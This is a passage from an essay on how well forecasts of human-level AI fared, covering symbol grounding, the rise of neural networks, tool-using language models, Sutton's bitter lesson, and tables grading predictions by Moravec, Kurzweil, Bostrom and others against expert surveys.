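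### Replies to Harnad

Harnad himself gave the most useful reply, writing in another footnote that grounding is strictly a problem only for people who want to explain the mind. If a symbol system does everything its builders want, they have no reason to care whether the symbols mean anything to the system. Most of the forecasts were about what machines would be able to do, so the objection matters for them only if ungrounded symbols make machines perform worse. Harnad suspected that they did, especially in robotics and machine vision.

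Robot builders found a partial answer in the early 1990s. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes a design that several groups arrived at more or less independently. The bottom layer runs fast reflexes, the top layer runs a slow planning program, and the middle layer chooses which reflexes to use, guided by the planner's output when it is available. The robot can keep acting while the planner runs, and the planner doesn't need a perfect model of the world. This made reasoning useful to a moving robot, but engineers still had to decide which sensor readings counted as, for example, "at the door". They could combine the parts for one building with acceptable effort, but had to redo some of the work for new objects and places.

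Other researchers had robots learn words. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) mentions Deb Roy's simulation of language learning from sights and sounds, and Angelo Cangelosi's work on robots that share symbols by interacting with each other. It reports that Luc Steels considered the grounding problem solved to some extent, and thought the next challenge was for machines to build networks of meaning by themselves. Steels's claim is plausible for small vocabularies of visible things, but grounding the words in a newspaper is much harder.

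Large language models learned from text, the kind of material Harnad had said could never be enough, but they did not solve his problem as he understood it. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) maintains that ChatGPT has no direct connection, through sensing and acting, between its words and the things they stand for. He suggests that it performs surprisingly well because of regularities in language itself, which may become useful only when a system has an enormous amount of text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that the models get around the problem because the people who wrote the text had already connected their words to the world. Harnad calls this kind of dependence parasitism.

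Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, describes two ways to defend the models. One can argue that thinking doesn't require senses, or accept that text-only models cannot think but point out that newer models have sensory capacities, because they also process images and sound and may control a body. Chalmers does not argue directly that language models think. We can assess the integrability argument without deciding whether they do, because a parasitic system can still perform the tasks. Harnad's objection was in any case aimed at symbolic AI, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, whereas John Searle's related argument about a man who answers questions in Chinese without understanding them was also aimed at neural networks.

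The success of learning from text also affects premise 2. Supporters of the integrability argument imagined researchers borrowing programs from their rivals, but language models' most valuable input was text that people had written for each other, which needed no specially designed connection.

### How neural networks took the lead

In 1998 even Bostrom, who wanted machines to learn like children, did not see neural networks as the obvious winner. Engineers usually trained these networks by backpropagation. The network makes a prediction, and a program compares it with the right answer, then works backward from the output to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the error. The program adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next examples.

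Bostrom had two doubts about this method besides its lack of resemblance to the brain. He thought training time rose dramatically with the number of neurons, and he could not see who would supply the right answer for each output neuron in ordinary life. A Hebbian rule needs no right answers because it strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, and he thought it might also scale better.

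Both doubts were reasonable in 1998. Engineers overcame the first with better techniques and much more computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 network that did most to convince researchers that large networks could recognize photographs, had about 650,000 neurons, far more than the few thousand Bostrom had thought practical, and 60 million adjustable connection strengths. The second doubt had a simple solution for language. When a network learns to predict the next word, its guess can be corrected against the word that actually follows, so nobody has to label the text.

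The psychologist Alison Gopnik gives three reasons for the revival of neural networks: new techniques known as deep learning, the exponential growth of computing power, and enormous data sets. These depended on one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A large data set is of little use to a network too small to learn from it, and a large network needs a fast computer.

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and later chief scientist of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when progress came mostly from making models larger (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He expected another age of research to begin in 2026. If he is right, faster computers were not always enough, and McCarthy was partly correct that the field needed new ideas.

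### What they owe to the three routes

Neural networks come closest to the looser kind of brain simulation. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* uses the term "neuromorphic AI" for systems that borrow elements from the brain, such as learning from reward and processing perceptions in a hierarchy, without copying it realistically. Today's networks have simplified neurons and connections that change with experience, much as Bostrom had hoped. But their designers did not need a brain scan or the detailed wiring of a newborn's cortex. In 2017, Google researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer, the design behind most language models. Bostrom was right that a general learning system could succeed with little biological detail, but wrong about its learning rule and the source of its experience.

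Robotics contributed less. Language models acquired most of their abilities without a body, which counts against the view that intelligence has to grow out of acting in the physical world. Moravec was right, though, that perception would improve with more computing power. Neural networks improved this way, first at recognizing speech and pictures. Developers also use trial and error, which Moravec had planned for his second generation of robots. After a model has learned from text, they can give it problems and reward correct answers. Similar networks now control some robots, with much less success.

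Symbolic AI contributed hardly any of language models' knowledge, since they got their common sense from ordinary text rather than hand-built knowledge bases like Cyc. It contributed more of the tools they use, including search methods and formal languages in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

### Joining networks to search, code and proof checkers

Programs that play the board game Go were an early success for this kind of combination. In DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. A search program used both to explore possible continuations. The networks let the search ignore most of the bad moves, and the search caught mistakes the networks would have made without looking ahead. AlphaGo closely resembled Yudkowsky's merged chess player, except that its intuition came from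 training and not from a human champion.

A language model is easier to connect to such tools. The model writes a request in a format that the surrounding software recognizes. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. With a search engine, it can look up facts missing from its training data. For a long calculation, it can write a short program and have the computer run it, which is far more reliable than predicting the digits one after another.

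Proof checkers correct the weakness that Lenat and Marcus complained of, that a model's answers can be plausible but wrong. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the writer has to state every step formally, and a program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The model can then make any number of bad guesses, because the checker will reject them. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

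This combination has produced major results. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a quantity called the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Logic programs had been proving theorems since 1956, and one called EQP had settled a sixty-year-old question in 1996 by searching for five weeks. What was new in 2026 was that one system could both find the ideas for a long proof and write them in a form a computer could check.

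These tools were easy to connect because engineers had designed them for people, so search engines, programming languages and proof checkers already accepted typed input. Few people in 2000 seem to have considered this. A model that could read and write could use the tools without anyone changing its network to add a reasoning module. Text served as the common standard that Moravec's two railroads had lacked. It is much less useful for joining a language model to a robot hand, which needs continuous and precisely timed control. The ease of combining routes therefore depends on which parts are being joined, and the worked example is misleading because it assigns a single level of difficulty to a whole route.

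The order of events also counts against the integrability argument as an explanation of neural networks' lead. They were ahead in speech and image recognition years before developers connected language models to these tools. ChatGPT could neither search the web nor run the programs it wrote when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and OpenAI began adding these abilities the following year. Tools strengthened a method that was already ahead, except perhaps in games such as Go, where search was part of the design from the start.

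### Sutton's rival explanation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) attributes the lead to growth in computing power and doesn't mention how easily the routes combine. He argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers tend to plan as though their computing power will stay the same, so building in their own knowledge looks like the best way to improve, and for a while it is. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use all of it overtakes theirs. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

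He supports this with four examples. In chess, deep search defeated Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, teams that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams using statistical methods that did much more calculation. Computer vision researchers had programs look for edges and simple shapes, but later discarded most of these methods in favor of deep learning.

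Sutton's explanation conflicts with the integrability argument because he thinks that building human knowledge into a system usually makes it more complicated and so less able to benefit from faster computers. He also thinks it takes time that researchers could have spent on general methods. A team that absorbed everything its rivals had built might therefore fall behind.

We can add his view to the worked example as a fourth route, general learning, whose figures fall whenever computing becomes cheaper. If it needs 28 years for each ability, it finishes in year 28, two years before the roboticists and without using anyone else's parts. If it can also use those parts, and joining them takes five years, it finishes in year 25. Recent history looks more like this version than the original, because a new route took the lead by itself and then proved easy to combine with some of the others' work.

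The four examples are less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue's openings and scoring system, for example, contained a good deal of human knowledge. Search was a central method of symbolic AI from the Logic Theorist onward, so half of what Sutton recommends comes from the tradition he seems to be criticizing. All four are also areas where computing power was the main limit. Robin Hanson had warned Moravec in 1998 that such areas are a biased sample, so progress in robot hands would be a harder test.

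His argument is strongest against hand-written facts, such as those in Cyc, and much weaker against tools. A proof checker has rules for deciding whether a step is valid, but none for choosing which theorem to try or how to prove it. A model that uses one can still learn, and can easily make use of more computing by trying more proofs.

Language models only partly fit Sutton's account, as he acknowledged in a 2025 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *Richard Sutton*. They use massive amounts of computing, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text. Sutton expects that systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens, could perform much better. If they do, he said, language models will be another instance of the bitter lesson. In his view, a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world,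 and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

Patel replied that text could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Developers had already used rewards to train models to solve mathematics problems, and one model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a model can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation alone, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became attached to it.

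AlphaProof is an example of what Patel had in mind, because it began with a model trained on human text and then improved by practice. But it practiced only mathematics, which Sutton had already treated as a special case, so it does not show whether the same approach would work for learning the consequences of actions in the world. Sutton would have a much stronger case if a system that learned only from its own experience, without human text, overtook language models at a wide range of practical tasks.

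## How accurate were the predictions?

None of the three routes led directly to the language models of 2026, but a forecaster could still have been right about the date after choosing the wrong route. The table lists the main forecasts from about 1988 to 2001 in order of deadline and shows how each fared by its author's own test. It includes forecasts by two people who wrote about machine intelligence in general: Peter Cochrane, who was head of research at the British telephone company BT, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

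| Forecaster | Route | Claim | Date | Method | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1989 | Symbolic AI | Cyc learns mostly by reading | End of 1994 | Project plan | Missed |
| De Garis, 1993 | Brain simulation, loosely | An artificial brain has a billion neurons | 2001 | Project plan | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Brain simulation | A supercomputer is as fast as a brain | 2004 to 2008 (low estimate), 2015 to 2024 (high) | Hardware trend | Met |
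| Moravec, 1988 | Robotics | A $10 million supercomputer reaches 10^13 ops | Before 2010 | Hardware trend | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robotics | A lizard-like robot does almost any simple chore | 2010 | Product plan | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Brain simulation | Researchers know the brain's basic principles well enough to program them | 2012 | Judgment | Missed |
| Cochrane | None in particular | A machine equals the human brain | 2016 | Judgment | Met for speed, missed for ability |
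| Kurzweil, 1999 | Brain simulation | A $1,000 computer is as fast as a brain | 2019 | Hardware trend | Missed |
| Vinge | None in particular | Machines are more intelligent than people | 2014 to 2020 | Judgment, helped by hardware trends | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | AI that improves itself | The AI overtakes people | 2005 to 2020 | Judgment | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Brain simulation | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Hardware trend and brain scanning | Partly met |
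| Bostrom, 1998 | Brain simulation | Superintelligence exists | 2033 | Hardware trend and neuroscience | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robotics | A freely moving machine has a person's intellectual abilities | 2040 | Hardware trend and product plan | Open |

Only two of the thirteen forecasts came true without qualification, and both were about the speed of supercomputers. Kurzweil's forecast for personal computers was wrong because he thought they would need to be much faster. He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed in 2023. That forecast was wrong too, since even a $2,000 gaming card of 2025 fell well short of it.

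Whether Cochrane's date was right depends on what it means for a machine to equal a brain. By 2016 the fastest supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's estimate for more than ten years, but the best AI programs could each do only one kind of thing, such as play Go.

Vinge and Yudkowsky predicted AI beyond human level, and no machine in 2020 came close. Vinge allowed more time in his best-known essay, from 1993, where he wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so that forecast could still prove right. In 1999, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for a "seed AI", one that keeps improving its own program, to surpass people. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He acknowledges the forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but objects to people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could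 do better.

Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test was much more accurate. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, four years before his deadline. An expert with several hours to ask questions would be harder to fool, so whether his prediction has already come true depends on how strict the test must be.

Bostrom's forecast is still open because he defined superintelligence as beating people in practically every field. AI systems in 2026 were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but that does not meet his definition. It is also doubtful that he predicted superintelligence for 2033, since in 2008 he gave that less than an even chance. Moravec's 2040 machine has to move around freely, so no language model can meet his test without a robot that works much better than those of 2026.

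The table may make forecasters look more consistently overoptimistic than they were, because only predictions whose dates have passed, such as 2005, can have been proved too early so far. We won't know whether a later date, such as 2040, was too early or too late until AI arrives or the date passes.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

How accurate Moravec was depends heavily on how one reads his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec reasons that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers will reach this speed by about 2010, so strong AI should arrive around then. If the real Moravec believed this, he was badly wrong.

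Several readers objected in the essay's comments. One quoted the sentence that seemed to be Yudkowsky's source, in which Moravec made only a hardware forecast of when supercomputers and personal computers would reach the speed he thought a humanlike machine needed. Another argued that Moravec thought researchers needed this computing power before the real work could begin, and did not commit to how long that work would take.

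The book also predicted what machines would be able to do, not only their hardware, but those forecasts are for 2028 and 2038. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes its opening, where Moravec states his belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years". The publisher's description on LibraryThing's *Mind Children* page says he expected machines to equal people within forty years, and not only in their capacity to reason. Commenters traced the forty-year figure to a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years".

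| What Moravec predicted in 1988 | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI once a supercomputer is fast enough (Yudkowsky's reading) | About 2010 | Missed |
| A $10 million supercomputer with 10^13 ops | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| A $1,000 personal computer with 10^13 ops | 2030 | Met by 2025 |
| Machines equal people | 2028 | Open |
| Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open |

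Moravec was partly responsible for the confusion. He begins his 2004 note by promising to explain how his expectations about "the time of arrival of human level robotic intelligence" had changed, but nearly every date in it is for a computer of a certain speed. He seems to have thought that a fast, cheap computer was the main thing missing, and so switched from one kind of forecast to the other without saying so.

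Even so, Moravec probably meant the date for personal computers, not 2010. He argued for years that progress depended on the computers ordinary researchers could use, and he pointed out in the same note that the supercomputers of the early 2000s were not available for robotics. Yudkowsky conceded only that by 1998 Moravec might have been making an updated version of the same mistaken argument. Yudkowsky also dated the first supercomputer with 10^13 ops to 2008, four years after Virginia Tech's Macintosh cluster passed that speed.

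### Collecting the predictions

Individual forecasters can be lucky or unlucky, so it helps to look at many together. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at MIRI, then known as the Singularity Institute, had found in publications since 1950. Of these, 95 were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median for a group of experts. Some forecasters had given a date only for superintelligence or for something a little below human level. Armstrong used those dates unchanged, reasoning that there were few of them and that the errors would roughly cancel out.

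Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. One, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They found that the predictions did not follow this pattern. Of the 55 for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

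The predictions gave more support to the other joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. One possible explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for the forecast to be proved wrong during the researcher's current career. Armstrong and Sotala did not test this explanation, and about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. Most of the famous predictions from around 2000 also fell outside it. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test was 30 years ahead, Bostrom's for superintelligence about 36, and Moravec's for a humanlike robot 41.

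Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most striking claim was that experts did no better than anyone else, because the two groups' predictions looked almost identical. The claim turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, and a possible entry was "expert authority", which could mean either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the same as the supposed number of experts.

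Experts who gave an argument had therefore been counted as non-experts. Moravec, Brooks and Kurzweil were in both groups, because each had made several predictions and gave arguments for only some of them. In his own note, also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Sotala, 2016), Kaj Sotala explained that his coding of the data had been misunderstood. He pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had made the data public.

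Armstrong then did a new comparison, which Grace published with her correction. It separates researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who were explicitly trying to build human-level AI, from other AI researchers.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
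| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions look quite different, though some groups are very small. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on it. These figures do not show which group was most accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed.

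AI Impacts points out that when predictions differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, but the whole collection may still be a reasonable guide to how uncertain we should be. The original study's advice to be much less certain about any one date therefore still holds after the correction, but its claim that expertise adds nothing does not.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 172 predictions about the world of 2009. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the nine volunteers' ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Both groups found slightly more than a tenth of the predictions impossible to decide.

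Kurzweil's own grades were much higher. He counted 102 out of 108 predictions correct in one assessment and 127 out of 147 in another. Part of the difference comes from how graders split a sentence into separate predictions. For example, he wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that most local roads would stay the same. One commenter suspected that he called things "common" when they were only on sale. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his record hard to score.

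It is hard to say whether 30 to 42 percent is good, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong thought it was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were specific. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of them in 2020, they rated about half as plainly false and about a quarter as true or weakly true.

According to a later comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were more accurate about software than about hardware. He expected new kinds of hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, that did not arrive. Speech recognition and translation on portable devices did become good enough for ordinary conversation, though only shortly before his deadline, and the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect this. He was also right that large neural networks would be in wide use. These results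 are more relevant to human-level AI than his overall grade, which also covers predictions about virtual reality and roads.

### What the surveys found

People with dramatic views may be more likely to publish predictions, but a survey also gets answers from people who would not have written an article about the subject. Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected several early surveys alongside their own in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

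In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. The published figures are 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom report them as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, the largest group expected such a computer only after 2022. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work by 1985 was therefore not typical of computer scientists' views a few years later.

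AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, marked fifty years since the meeting that founded the field. Of 123 people who answered one question, 41 percent thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought they never would. Only 18 percent of those who answered a separate question thought scientists already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought, or would within ten years, whereas Bostrom had guessed 2012 for something similar.

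The table compares the main surveys. For all but the first two, the answer is the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50 percent chance of success.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Show adult human intelligence | Most common: more than 50 years |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference participants | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 82% said more than 50 years or never |
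| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 participants | Pass the Turing test; do Nobel-level research | 2040; 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 participants | Reach human-level intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 people from four groups | Do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2058 |
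| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | 296 authors at the same conferences | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Thousands of authors | Outperform people at every task | 2047 |

Respondents in 2011 expected to wait 39 years and those in 2019 expected 41, about twice as long as in the joke that AI is always twenty years away. But the surveys used different tests and asked different people, so small changes between them mean little. Participants at AGI conferences were not a random sample, and only 31 percent of the people Müller and Bostrom invited took part.

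Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most, letting people choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, followed by several approaches at around 40 percent, including neural networks. Faster hardware got 37 percent and large data sets 36. The three routes ranked lower, with 35 percent choosing embodied systems, 29 percent whole brain emulation, and 21 percent systems based on logic. Robotics as a separate choice got only 4 percent. Nearly half of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did. By 2013, people who favored a particular approach no longer gave noticeably earlier or later dates than the others.

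The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked some people for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The first group gave much shorter timelines. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 49 people who had taken part in 2016. Their forecast as a group moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this may be chance. Yet researchers in 2019 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, 25 years earlier than those surveyed in 2016 had expected.

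Opinions changed sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, describe the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question a year before. But when the survey asked about the full automation of labor, the answer was 2116, 69 years later. Automating jobs also requires employers to adopt the machines, but it is hard to believe that this would take most of a century. Respondents probably had not considered whether their two answers were consistent.

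AI's progress in mathematics and programming had made the 2023 answers out of date by late 2026. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power had moved to the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. These forecasts are not fully independent, because they are all influenced by the same new AI models and by each other. Still, the shift shows that experts changed their views in response to progress in AI much more than they anticipated it.

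### Which methods did best?

Forecasts based on hardware trends gave the most accurate dates, and those based on project plans gave the least accurate. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" explains this well. Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, such as making chips faster. Thousands of engineers contribute to it, so one team's delay hardly affects the total. Insight means finding an idea that nobody has had yet, and its timing is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

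Lenat and de Garis planned as if their projects needed only steady work. Lenat counted the facts his team had to enter, and de Garis counted the circuits his machine could evolve in a day. But Lenat's plan also required making Cyc read, and de Garis's required designing a whole brain from small circuits, and nobody knew how to do either. Armstrong and Sotala cite research that people are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it, but Lenat and de Garis were each running their own project.

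It can be hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs only grind or also an insight. Armstrong and Sotala considered whole brain emulation one of the few routes whose supporters had made a convincing case that grind would be enough. Scanning and computing have improved steadily, but researchers still don't know how to work out what a neuron does from its appearance, and that may require an insight.

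Expert judgment had mixed results. People learn to judge well when they make similar decisions repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Chip designers get this feedback with every new generation of chips, but no one had seen a human-level machine arrive. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that models outperform their judgment. Experts were more reliable when they identified a particular obstacle. For example, McCarthy's doubts about adding more facts to Cyc and Brooks's doubts about robot hands have held up much better than most dates for human-level AI.

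Even accurate hardware forecasts may not help much in predicting AI itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast researchers learn to build AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters could plot only the first of these. Depending on how good their ideas were, researchers might match the brain on a slower machine or fail to match it on a much faster one. This objection holds even if Moravec never predicted AI for 2010.

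In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman defended giving computing power the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Faster computers also let researchers run more experiments and use methods that were previously too slow. Another commenter replied that a constant number of researchers can keep producing better programs, so slow growth in their number does not mean that their ideas contribute little.

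An experiment described in the same discussion compared the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship with a modern one. A team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power by using modern software, or for less than a thousandth of the cost by using modern hardware, so by this measure hardware seems to have mattered more. But software looks far more important if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old program barely improves beyond a certain point however fast the computer is.

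More recent forecasters have tried to repair Moravec's method. A long report by Ajeya Cotra, summarized in the essay *Biological Anchors*, again starts from biology. Cotra gave most weight to the computing power needed to train a neural network as large as a brain, which Moravec had left out, and allowed for programs to improve over time. She also gave probabilities instead of a single date: 10 percent for AI that transforms society by 2031, 50 percent by 2052, and almost 80 percent by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected this method as well, although he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Cotra is at least open about her uncertainty, but her range is so wide that it will be hard to show she was wrong.

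### The right date by the wrong route

If machines descended from today's language models can do nearly all human mental work by 2030, Kurzweil's date for machines as intelligent as people will have been right. But he expected researchers to get there by scanning the brain and copying its design, which nobody has done. Whether he deserves credit depends on why we are scoring him. For a government that had used his forecast to prepare for 2030, only the date would matter, and it would have been ready on time. His mistake about the method should matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to believe his next forecast, because he might not be so lucky again with the same reasoning.

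Luck is a serious possibility here. Forecasters have given dates spread over more than a century, so some of them will be right whenever human-level AI arrives. To help separate luck from good reasoning, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a prediction would still have come true if history had gone differently in some way the forecaster ignored. They found Moore's law does fairly well on this test, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

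Forecasts of human-level AI have been less accurate. Language models depended on the enormous amount of text people put online and on the market that video games created for graphics chips. The models would probably have arrived later without either, but Kurzweil's calculation would have been the same.

Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil each deserve partial credit. Bostrom was right to favor general learning systems but wrong about how they would learn, and Moravec was right that cheaper computing would matter a great deal. If machines reach superintelligence by 2033, Bostrom will deserve some credit for his reasoning as well as his date, and so will Moravec if robots match people by 2040. Kurzweil deserves the same credit as Moravec for focusing on computing power, but none for his forecasts about brain scanning.

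Lenat predicted that machines would learn mostly by reading, and they now do. But language models came about 25 years after his deadline and without the hand-written knowledge he considered necessary. His forecast was specifically about Cyc, so it counts as a miss.
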